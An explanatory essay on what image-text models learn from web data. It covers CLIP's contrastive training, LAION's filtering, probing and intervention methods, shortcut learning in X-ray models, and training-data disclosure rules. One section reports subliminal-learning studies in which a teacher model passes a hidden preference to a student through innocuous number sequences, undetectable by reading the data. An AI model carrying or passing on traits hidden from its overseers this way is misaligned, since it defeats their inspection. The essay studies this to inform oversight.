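# What multimodal models learn from public data, and why so little of it is known

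## How multimodal models learn from public collections of images and text

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that handles more than one kind of data. Those that handle images and text can find photographs that fit a caption, answer questions about a picture, or produce a new picture from a written description. Nearly all of them learn from public collections, which are sets of hundreds of millions or billions of training items that software has gathered from openly accessible web pages. A collection this large has too many items for its makers to look through. Some developers publish their collections, but many do not.

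### Image-text pairs

Multimodal models usually train on image-text pairs, each made up of an image and text that appeared with it on the web. The text may be a title, a caption or the image's alt-text, which is stored in the page's code and shown when the browser cannot display the image. Screen readers speak alt-text aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index pages without analysing the pictures.

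Much of this text describes its image badly. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites earlier findings that alt-text coverage was only about 50% even on reputable, high-traffic sites, and that just 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets in one study had any. Where alt-text exists, it may be a filename, a stereotype, or filler meant to raise the page's search ranking. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) filtered a collection of 100 million photographs from the site Flickr to keep only those with a title or description in natural English, which left about 15 million. Many images in the collection had an automatically generated filename as a title, or a "description" that recorded the camera's exposure settings.

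Even text that fits its image can contain little detail. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues give a few examples in *LAION-5B*, their paper on the public collection of that name, which they released in 2022. The image that best matches "a dog rolling in the snow at sunset" has the caption "sun snow dog". A pink photo of Tokyo has the caption "pink, japan, aesthetic image", which lists a colour, a country and a judgement of taste without showing a model which word goes with which part of the picture.

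### Contrastive training

Older image classifiers learned from labels that people had fixed in advance. The standard version of ImageNet, the best-known labelled collection, assigns each training image to one of 1,000 categories. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to train models on raw web text instead. Their first model tried to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write such different things next to similar pictures. A simpler model that predicted which words occurred, ignoring their order, learned to recognise the ImageNet categories three times as fast. Training a model to match images with texts, rather than predict words, made learning another four times as fast. The matching model became CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), and models like it, which score how well an image and a text match, are called contrastive models.

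CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or the text. Both lists contain the same number of entries (768 in one widely used size of the model), so a program can compare them directly. It scales each embedding to length 1, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum, called the cosine similarity, is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

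Training proceeds in batches. From a batch of *N* pairs the program computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives *N* similarities for the true pairs and *N*² − *N* for mismatches. Write *s*<sub>ij</sub> for the similarity of image *i* and text *j*, and α for a positive multiplier. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

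The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image *i* among all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for text *i* among all the images. The loss is symmetric because it counts both directions equally. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts both encoders slightly to make true pairs more similar and mismatched pairs less similar.

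Suppose a batch contains two images and their captions, one image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, and α is 10. Multiplying the similarities by α gives 3 and 2. Since *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*² about 7.4, the right caption gets a probability of 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73, and this image adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the first part of the sum. Further training can lower that figure by raising the image's similarity to its own caption, lowering its similarity to the other caption, or increasing α.

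CLIP also learns the multiplier, which starts at about 14. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues explain in *Sparse CLIP* (2026) that a larger multiplier sharpens the probabilities and lets the model learn from harder examples. CLIP needs that sharpness because its training batches held 32,768 pairs. If one right caption scored 0.30 and all 32,767 wrong ones scored 0.20, a multiplier of 10 would give the right caption a probability below 0.0001, while a multiplier of 100 would give it about 0.40.

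A model can use almost any regularity in an image to pick its caption out of 32,768, including the breed of a dog, a photo agency's watermark, or the kind of room in which people tend to photograph dogs. The formula has no term that separates the subject of a caption from things that tend to appear with it.

A trained contrastive model can sort images into categories it was not given as labels in training. The user writes the category names as short texts, embeds them, and assigns each image to the category whose text embedding is nearest to the image's. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

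### How other models reuse the encoders

A generative vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most developers build one by attaching a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a typical case. The image encoder is Google's SigLIP 2, which is similar to CLIP. A small network, the "merger", converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model then writes the answer. The Qwen team first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens (words, pieces of words and their visual equivalents), then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion more. Training then continued with longer inputs.

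This was still the dominant design in late 2026, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), and the range of popular encoders is narrow. In a comparison of encoders attached to two language models, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), versions of SigLIP 2 took the top nine places. Developers use existing encoders partly because someone else has already paid for the training. Google ran the 400-million-parameter version of SigLIP 2 through 40 billion image-text examples, with a batch size of about 32,000, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). A developer who downloads the encoder gets whatever it learned from those examples, and so do the makers of every product built on the result. Later training can change some of this, but in the largest Gemma 4 models, for instance, the image encoder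 was frozen throughout the main training run, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

Reusing encoders may become less common. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has an image encoder that its developers trained from scratch together with the language model, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate encoder at all. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared encoders trained jointly with the language model to encoders trained beforehand. They trained every model from scratch on the same pool of data, with the same total amount of computing, and the jointly trained encoders did as well on questions about images. This suggests that developers reuse encoders largely out of habit and to save resources. Developers who train a new encoder no longer depend on another company's, but the new one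 usually learns from web images too.

Most text-to-image models, which produce an image from a written description, use diffusion. During training, software compresses an image, adds random noise to the compressed version, and trains a network to remove the noise, with the caption as a second input. The 4-billion-parameter generator in *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026) was trained this way. To make a new picture, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text.

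The network receives that text as embeddings, which for several years often came from CLIP. The website labindex lists DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion among the generators that use CLIP. Newer systems tend to take the embeddings from a language model. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) and *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) both use a frozen Qwen3 model. The second also grades the finished images by their CLIP similarity to the captions.

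### How a public collection comes together

CLIP was also used to choose training data for later models. OpenAI released the model but never the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on, and in 2021 the non-profit group LAION set out to build an open substitute. Its first large dataset, LAION-400M, had 413,871,335 pairs. LAION-5B followed with 5.85 billion, which a person would need about 185 years to look through at one second per pair.

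Schuhmann and colleagues began with Common Crawl, a public archive whose recent snapshots each cover around 3 billion web pages. One program searched the archive's records of page code for image tags with alt-text and stored each image's address with its text. Another program predicted the text's language. About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the images. The team discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with images that were redundant, too large or possibly malicious.

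The last step removed the most pairs. The team used an existing CLIP model to compute the cosine similarity of image and text for every remaining pair, and dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. In the batch of two above, the caption at 0.30 would have stayed and the one at 0.20 would have gone. This left just under 6 billion of some 50 billion pairs. Birhane and colleagues note that the cut-off for LAION-400M had been 0.3. No person read the captions, and the CLIP model used to score them was itself trained on pairs that outsiders have never seen.

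LAION published tables listing each image's address, text, size, similarity score and automatic estimates of whether it carries a watermark or sexual content. About 2.3 billion of the texts are in English and about as many are in more than 100 other languages. The language-detection program could not identify the language of the remaining 1.27 billion, often because the text was only the name of a product or place. LAION also selected 120 million "aesthetic" images by applying a simple scoring rule to CLIP embeddings, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on this subset, among others. CLIP was therefore used twice in selecting Stable Diffusion's training images, and it also supplied the model's text embeddings.

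### What recent models train on

Developers still use image-text pairs from the web, but now mix them with many other kinds of data. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, gives an unusually full list. StepFun used LAION and other open collections, pages from Common Crawl and its own crawler, and images found through keyword searches on Baidu and Bing. When a web page had several possible texts for an image, StepFun used CLIP similarity to help choose among them. It also added about 80 million full-page documents, 15 million educational items, 23 million examples of how to use apps and computer screens, and about 400 million examples that teach a model to locate or count objects.

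Developers commonly make up for weak web captions by having a model write new ones. Qwen gave each image's original text to one of its earlier models, which used it to write a fuller description. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach for a text-to-image model, with new captions in Chinese and English for a mixture of web, licensed and synthetic images. Rewritten captions fit their images better, but they also reflect what the captioning model tends to pick up, assume or omit.

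Captions teach a model mainly what a picture shows. To teach how pictures are used within a text, developers add "interleaved" documents, in which words and images alternate as on the original page. The interleaved documents in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) come from scientific PDFs, while Qwen used websites and whole books. Part of the interleaved material in *LongCat-Next* (2026) consists of image-text pairs from open web pages, filtered again by CLIP score. According to AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2* model page, Kimi K3's visual material also includes video, games and computer-aided design files.

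These descriptions differ greatly in detail. Google DeepMind describes the contents of Gemma 4's main training data in one sentence, which names web documents, code, images and audio. StepFun's list is more detailed, but it gives only the kinds and quantities of data. It does not set out what the model should learn about doctors, dogs or Japan, because no such specification exists.

Radford and colleagues gathered CLIP's data using a list of 500,000 search terms, which began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They took up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each term so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. The terms determined only which pairs were included and were not part of the loss, so a pair included because its text contained "violin" also taught the model about the player, the clothes and the room. People choose the data and the objective,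 but training produces whatever concepts and links between them lower the loss. The model represents these in embeddings whose individual numbers have no labels, so researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to break the embeddings into readable parts.

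## What it means for a model to contain knowledge or a hidden association

People say that a model has memorized a photograph, learned what a violin is, or learned to expect violinists to be women. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, and one can be true of a model when the others are false.

### Five things a model can learn

A model has memorised a training example if it retains something about that example that it would not have learned from the rest of the data. Suppose a model links the caption "Anna's first recital" to a red chair that appears in the photograph but not in the caption. The model may have memorised this image-caption pair, or it may have learned the link from many other recital photographs with red chairs. To tell these apart, researchers train a reference model without that pair and check whether it makes the same link, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language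 Modeling* (2024) explains.

A model represents a concept if its internal activity differs consistently between inputs that involve the concept and inputs that do not. This difference has to hold for new examples, so a model that represents violins also responds to violins that were not in its training data.

A model has learned an association between two concepts when the presence of one changes how the model treats the other. For example, a model associates violins with concert halls if adding a violin to a picture of a room makes the model match the picture more strongly with "concert hall".

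A spurious correlation is a link that held in the training data but is not a sound basis for the task. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which a model "predicted" from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. Knees do not show whether someone drinks beer, so the model must have used something else in those images that happened to correlate with it.

A social bias is an association between a group of people and a trait, role or treatment that can harm members of the group. In 2021, for example, OpenAI reported that one neuron (a single unit of a neural network) in CLIP linked the Middle East with terrorism.

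These categories overlap, and some of them depend on what the model is for. Text printed on a photograph is a good clue for finding the photograph's caption, which is what CLIP learned to do, but a spurious one for diagnosing a lung disease. Nobody can therefore identify all of a model's spurious associations without knowing how people will use the model. A social bias also need not be spurious, because an association can reflect an accurate statistic about a group and still harm individuals when a model applies it to them.

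### Hidden from whom

A hidden association is one that the people responsible for a model have not anticipated and that their usual tests do not show. Other people may have noticed it, so it helps to ask who has missed it.

A model's developer may be the first to notice something it has learned. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read. Reading was not a stated goal of CLIP's training, but it helps the model match pictures with captions. Because CLIP can read, a handwritten word in a photograph can often fool it about what the photograph shows.

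A benchmark that marks only the final answer does not distinguish a model that used the picture from one that relied on what such pictures usually contain. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until no outlines were recognisable, and checked which answers stayed the same throughout. On RePOPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. Some of the unchanged answers may have rested on colours or shapes that survived most of the blurring.

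An association can also be hidden from someone who reads the training data. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, instructed a vision-language model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, so none of the remaining data mentioned cats. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 100,000 of these replies and used it as the text encoder of an image generator. The generator produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original encoder (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 14.6) when given the prompt "My favorite cute creature."

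Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, found something similar with pictures. They trained teacher models to prefer a certain animal or facial attribute, then had them count coloured shapes and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students trained on those numbers chose the teacher's favourite up to about 10 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. Hatami and colleagues conclude that checking the training data may not be enough, and that developers should also evaluate the student after training.

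It is unclear how far these results extend. The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the method Amjith and colleagues used. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Developers, including Qwen's, now train models on captions written by earlier models, so the results matter here, but both experiments used numbers, and captions might behave differently.

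### Three tests

Researchers have three main ways to show that a model contains something. They can test the model's behaviour by giving it inputs and examining the outputs. They can try to decode it, usually by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the concept is present. Or they can intervene by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the output changes to match.

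*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word "representation", and finds a similar division. Some apply it to any internal state that carries information about the world. Others require the information to be useful and in a form that the rest of the system could use, and a third group requires the system to actually use it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding takes the strictest view, that the system must use the information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about what a model represents less general, by tying each one to a single task.

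The tests can disagree even in a tiny network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one that takes a number *x* and computes three hidden values, which we can call *a*, *b* and *c*. It sets *a* and *c* equal to *x* and leaves *b* at 0. It then computes its output as

$$y = 0\cdot a + 2\cdot b + 1\cdot c$$

so the output always equals *x*. A probe can read the input perfectly from *a*, but changing *a* does nothing, because the output ignores it. A probe learns nothing from *b*, which is always 0, but raising *b* by 1 raises the output by 2. Only *c* passes both tests.

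Interventions can also mislead. Suppose the input is 2, so the hidden values are (2, 0, 2). A researcher suspects that the network carries its input along the direction that combines *a* and *b* equally. She runs the network on the input 6, measures the activity along that direction, and copies it into the run on 2. The hidden values become (4, 2, 2) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, as if the input had been 6. The intervention has worked, but neither *a* nor *b* affects the output in normal operation. The two inputs produced different values of *a*, and copying that difference along the combined direction activated *b*, which is otherwise zero.

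Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of axes is partly arbitrary in a network this simple. But they found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences where it has to choose between two names. Copying activity along one direction in one layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, while copying the entire layer's activity raised it by 8%.

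Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that part of a network does not matter when it does. The network may contain backup components that become active when researchers disable the part that normally produces an output, so the output barely changes.

Larger models often contain information that does not reach their answers. Zhou and colleagues showed models pictures of animals with an edited number of legs, such as an ostrich with three, and asked how many legs the animal had. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly for 138 of 197 unedited pictures, but for only 6 of the edited ones. In 49.8% of the cases where it gave the animal's usual number of legs, a probe on one of the middle layers gave the true number a probability above one half. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter version was 62.5%. The researchers also copied the smaller model's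 internal activity from its run on the edited picture into its run on the original. This had little effect on the answer in the early and middle layers and a much larger effect near the end. The correct count could therefore be decoded from layers where changing the activity hardly affected the answer.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied models' wrong answers to questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They attribute 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors, and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, to information that the model had encoded but failed to use. A probe may succeed by picking up some other cue, or fail to extract information that is there, so they also worked out how the estimate would change with an imperfect probe, using versions of the images that made the relevant evidence easier or harder to see. Under their assumptions, the share was at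 least 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

### The San Francisco case

Researchers also cannot always find where a model represents something it plainly recognises. When OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP in 2021, they noticed that it could often tell that a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes even from which neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. They had found most neurons in the version they studied easy to interpret, so they looked for one that responded to the city, but did not find it. They also had little success tracing the recognition back to simpler parts, such as "California" and "city". OpenAI wrote that the information was probably somewhere in the model's activity, "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold". A direction here is a pattern spread over many neurons, and a manifold is a curved surface in the space of possible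 activity, which no single direction describes.

CLIP passes the behavioural test for recognising San Francisco. The photographs are only anecdotal evidence, with no count of hits and misses, but Radford and colleagues had also shown that CLIP could identify quite precisely where photographs were taken.

Whether CLIP passes the decoding test depends on what counts as decoding. When CLIP compares a photograph with a text such as "a photo taken in San Francisco", it uses the numbers in the text's embedding to weight those in the image's embedding and adds up the results, much as a simple probe would. If CLIP recognised the city in this way, the final image embedding must contain a direction that helps to separate San Francisco from the alternatives, and the text encoder supplies that direction. The researchers' search therefore showed that no single neuron they examined held the information,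 not that the information was impossible to decode. They could not say how the network arrived at it.

A researcher would learn little by intervening on the final embedding. Removing the San Francisco direction there would lower the match with the San Francisco text, but that follows from how CLIP computes the match. To learn more, she would have to intervene earlier in the network, and she would need to know where.

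It is unclear which of the five things CLIP has learned in this case. It may represent San Francisco as a concept. It may have separate associations between the city's name and, say, steep streets, bay windows and a certain kind of light that together identify most photographs of it. It may also have memorised particular landmarks. All three would produce the behaviour OpenAI saw, but they would lead to different errors. For example, a model that relies on steep streets and bay windows would be more likely to mistake another hilly city for San Francisco.

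### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also give correct answers for reasons that would worry its users. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

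Researchers had mostly studied the effect in models that learn from labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for it in models that learn without labels, including CLIP, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

Such models do not output a diagnosis or a category that one could trace back to the image. They output embeddings. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore asked why a model gives two images similar embeddings, using a method called BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a number that a network has computed and works backwards through the layers, dividing the number among the units that produced it until it reaches the pixels. If Φ<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the *k*-th number in the embedding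 of image *x*, and *y* is the similarity of images *x* and *x*′, then

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(y)=\sum_{k}\mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

The symbol ⊗ means that the method multiplies the contribution of every part of the first image by that of every part of the second. Suppose one embedding number is 0.6 for the first image and 0.5 for the second, so it adds 0.30 to their similarity. If a letter stamped on the first image supplied 0.5 of the 0.6, and a letter on the second supplied 0.4 of the 0.5, the two letters account for 0.20 of that 0.30. Adding these products over all the embedding numbers shows which pairs of regions make the images similar. The researcher does not need labels or a guess about what the model might be doing wrong.

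In the medical case, Kauffmann and colleagues tested PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. They simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of patients with the disease were available. Their dataset combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed the disease. A simple classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's embeddings was 88.6% accurate, counting both classes equally.

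That figure combined very different results for the two sources. The classifier got every NIH image right, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients in that set who did not have it. The 40% is a rough estimate based on about ten mistakes, because the test set contained only 25 GitHub images without COVID-19. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because of writing on the images, not because of the lungs. The researchers also traced the classifier's own decisions to the writing, so this explanation for the errors does not rest on the 40% alone.

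PubMedCLIP inherited this habit from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The team also found the habit in CLIP itself. They trained a classifier on CLIP's embeddings to tell eight kinds of truck apart, and it was right 85.0% of the time. When they added a logo to every picture, similar to one that appears on many garbage-truck photographs, accuracy fell to 80.5%, and more than half of the errors were other vehicles labeled as garbage trucks. Removing the few internal components that responded most to text brought accuracy back to 85.0%.

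The logo did not affect SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn from images without captions. But when the task was to recognise fish, they responded to the people holding the fish. The accuracy of Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on pictures with people in them, rebalanced so that a person's presence no longer indicated the species.

The industrial case involved a much simpler program that looked for manufacturing defects by comparing each product photograph with photographs of flawless products. It did well in tests, partly because it was responding to fine-grained noise in the images. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed away the noise, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all images slightly before the comparison solved most of the problem.

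Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these errors come less from the data than from the way the models learn. CLIP's task rewards attention to text and faces because they help identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same image, and often they can do this from a person in the middle of the picture alone. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different data, so comparing it with the other two cannot prove it.

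Later work suggests that medical models still have such problems. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied another medical model related to CLIP in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. Classifiers built on its internal activity ranked patients well, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The researchers also found patterns consistent with reliance on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, and on noise from particular scanners.

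### Why no complete account exists

No one can at present give a complete account of what a large multimodal model has learned. The argument for this has four premises:

1. No one can fully inspect the training data.
2. Inspecting the data would not settle what the model learned from it.
3. Tests of outputs cover only the inputs that someone chose to try.
4. Methods that examine a model's internals read only part of what is there, and can misread it.

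The first premise is the easiest to accept, since public collections are too large to look through and many are unpublished.

The second matters more, because it would still hold if every developer published everything. Kauffmann and colleagues traced errors to the learning method, and Amjith and colleagues passed a teacher model's preference for cats to another model through lists of numbers. Those numbers must differ from the ones a teacher without the preference would produce, so the data contain the information statistically, but a person reading them would not find it.

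The X-ray classifier illustrates the third premise. The test images included the ones that exposed the problem, but the problem was not visible in the overall score. Someone had to think of separating the images by source to find it.

The fourth premise is the most likely to weaken as methods improve. OpenAI wrote that studying single neurons could not completely document CLIP's behaviour. Researchers now have better tools, but they disagree about how often interventions mislead. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked several language models for interventions that succeed by activating parts of the network in ways that do not occur in normal use. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of this. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, after the researchers had excluded the directions that normally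 carry the answer from their search. Their check cannot reliably detect cases in which every unit stays within its usual range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the output in another.

The four premises do not prove the conclusion, because one method can fill another's gaps. CLIP's behaviour showed that it recognised San Francisco after a search for a neuron had failed. Conversely, when Amjith and colleagues trained a model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for purple, the colours in generated pictures barely changed. They could still identify the preference from the changes to the model's weights. Combining methods therefore gives a fuller account than any one of them, but none provides a way to check that the account is complete.

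In another sense, the developer already has a complete description of the model, because the weights and the program that runs them determine how it responds to any input. But the weights are a list of billions of numbers, and no one can tell by reading it whether the model links a disease to the lettering on an X-ray.

### Whether anyone needs one

One objection is that nobody needs such an account. A hospital that buys software to detect pneumonia wants to know whether it works on that hospital's patients. If it does, whatever else the model has learned about trucks or San Francisco makes no difference. Hospitals also check radiologists' qualifications and results without asking for an inventory of everything they know.

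This is a good argument when a model has one use, the test cases resemble the real ones, and conditions stay the same. It is weaker for an encoder that many developers reuse, because its maker cannot test it for uses that mostly do not exist yet. The LLaVA models that *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines take their image encoder from CLIP, and Idefics3 takes its from the SigLIP family. BIFOLD calls such shared models "a single point of failure". Each developer who builds on one can test the resulting product, but will probably test it for the problems that come to mind in that field. Many developers may then have to find and fix the same encoder flaw separately, which is why Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting it in the encoder.

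Conditions also change after testing. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how chest X-ray models routinely move from large referral centres to district hospitals and mobile screening units, which have different equipment and mark their images differently. No one re-examines the models' internals after the move. A model that learned to read a hospital's code in the corner of each image would pass every test at the first hospital and could fail at the next.

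An encoder's flaws do not always reach the finished product, though. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) argues that a language model can make up for some weaknesses in the encoder attached to it. The language model can also fail to use what the encoder provides. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* looked at 83 cases in which altering the picture had almost no effect on a model's answer. Probes on the encoders of six models could still tell altered pictures from unaltered ones 72% to 79% of the time. Developers who know about a flaw in an encoder therefore still have to test whether the product has it. They would have no reason to run that test if they didn't know about the flaw, and an accuracy score like the 88.6% for PubMedCLIP would not give them one.

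## What outsiders can find out about the training data

Most leading developers do not release their training data, so outsiders depend on what the developers disclose. A few collections are open to everyone, but researchers have usually searched only a small part of the data, and only for particular kinds of content.

### Public data and published collections

Most leading models learn from public data, such as photographs on open web pages, but their developers do not release the collections they make from it, or even a list of what is in them. According to Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, for example, the company's crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) gathers freely available material, including images and video. An outsider can visit the same pages but does not know which ones the crawler reached, which images were kept after filtering, or what text was paired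 with them in training.

Developers used to reveal more about their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) attributes the change to competition and to developers' wish to avoid liability. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and others publish, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the two are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition covered different companies and changed some questions. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) notes that training data remained one of the most opaque areas, especially its characteristics and how companies acquire it.

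### What California requires

Two laws now require developers to disclose information about their training data. California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that are available to the public in the state, including free ones. Developers must post a summary of their datasets on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the twelve topics the summary must address, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data and the number of data points, whether any of the data is copyrighted or personal, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer collected it.

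It is unclear how much detail the law requires. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced the bill's earlier requirement for a "description of each dataset" with one for a "high-level summary". The firm adds that a single summary of all of a developer's datasets would still arguably conflict with the law's purpose and text.

OpenAI posted a single summary for all its systems, the *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which is five short paragraphs long. It describes "datasets containing trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content" and divides the sources into public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Some of the material may be copyrighted, and some may include personal information. The summary does not name any datasets or websites or state how much of the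 data is images. Readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI's image generator and its chatbot were trained on the same images.

The wording of California's *Civil Code section 3111* leaves another gap, because it covers the data "used by the developer" to train the system. If a company attaches Google's SigLIP 2 encoder to its own language model, then on a plain reading it has to describe the data it used itself, but not the billions of image-text examples on which Google had already trained the encoder. The finished product may have learned most of its visual associations from those examples.

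### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every company that places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form companies have to use. They have to name the large public datasets they used, describe the private ones in general terms, identify their crawlers, and list the websites from which they took the most content. The list should cover the top 10% of all domains by amount of content taken. Small companies can stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

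Some of the form's gaps matter especially for models that handle images. The form does not ask for the mix of sources, and it offers only three ranges for the number of images. The highest is anything above one billion, so LAION-5B and a collection ten times its size would fall in the same range. The ranges for text are just as coarse. In a comparison by the blogger Maynard, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion parameters all fell in the highest text range.

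The form also has a section on synthetic data, but the instructions exclude using AI to "clean or enrich" existing data, and give text descriptions of images as an example. The section on removing illegal content likewise excludes how developers select data to make a model more capable. A developer could therefore complete the form correctly without revealing that it had used an earlier model to write most of its captions, or CLIP scores to choose which images to keep.

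In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked the form's box for more than one billion images and described them as covering "natural scenes, objects, people, and diagrams", but did not identify any of their sources. The only dataset it named was Common Crawl, which it listed only as a source of text. Where the form asks for a list of websites, OpenAI gave categories such as "community and general-interest sites".

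The form requires a company to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets it used for that type of data. OpenAI stated that it had used public image datasets but named none. Outsiders cannot find out whether the list is incomplete or no dataset exceeded 3%. In the second case, OpenAI must have used at least 34 datasets, because 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%.

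The dates are also hard to reconcile. In the EU document, OpenAI gives its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but in the California one it says data collection began in about 2018. OpenAI wasn't founded until 2015. The earlier date may refer to the age of the pages and the later one to when OpenAI copied them, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

Other companies are no more specific. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the private datasets the company obtained from third parties as covering "diverse domains and content types".

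The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin founded by Abeba Birhane, grades these documents. In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. By 7 August, the lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). None of the providers named the specific websites they crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which snapshot, so nobody could look up which pages had been available to them.

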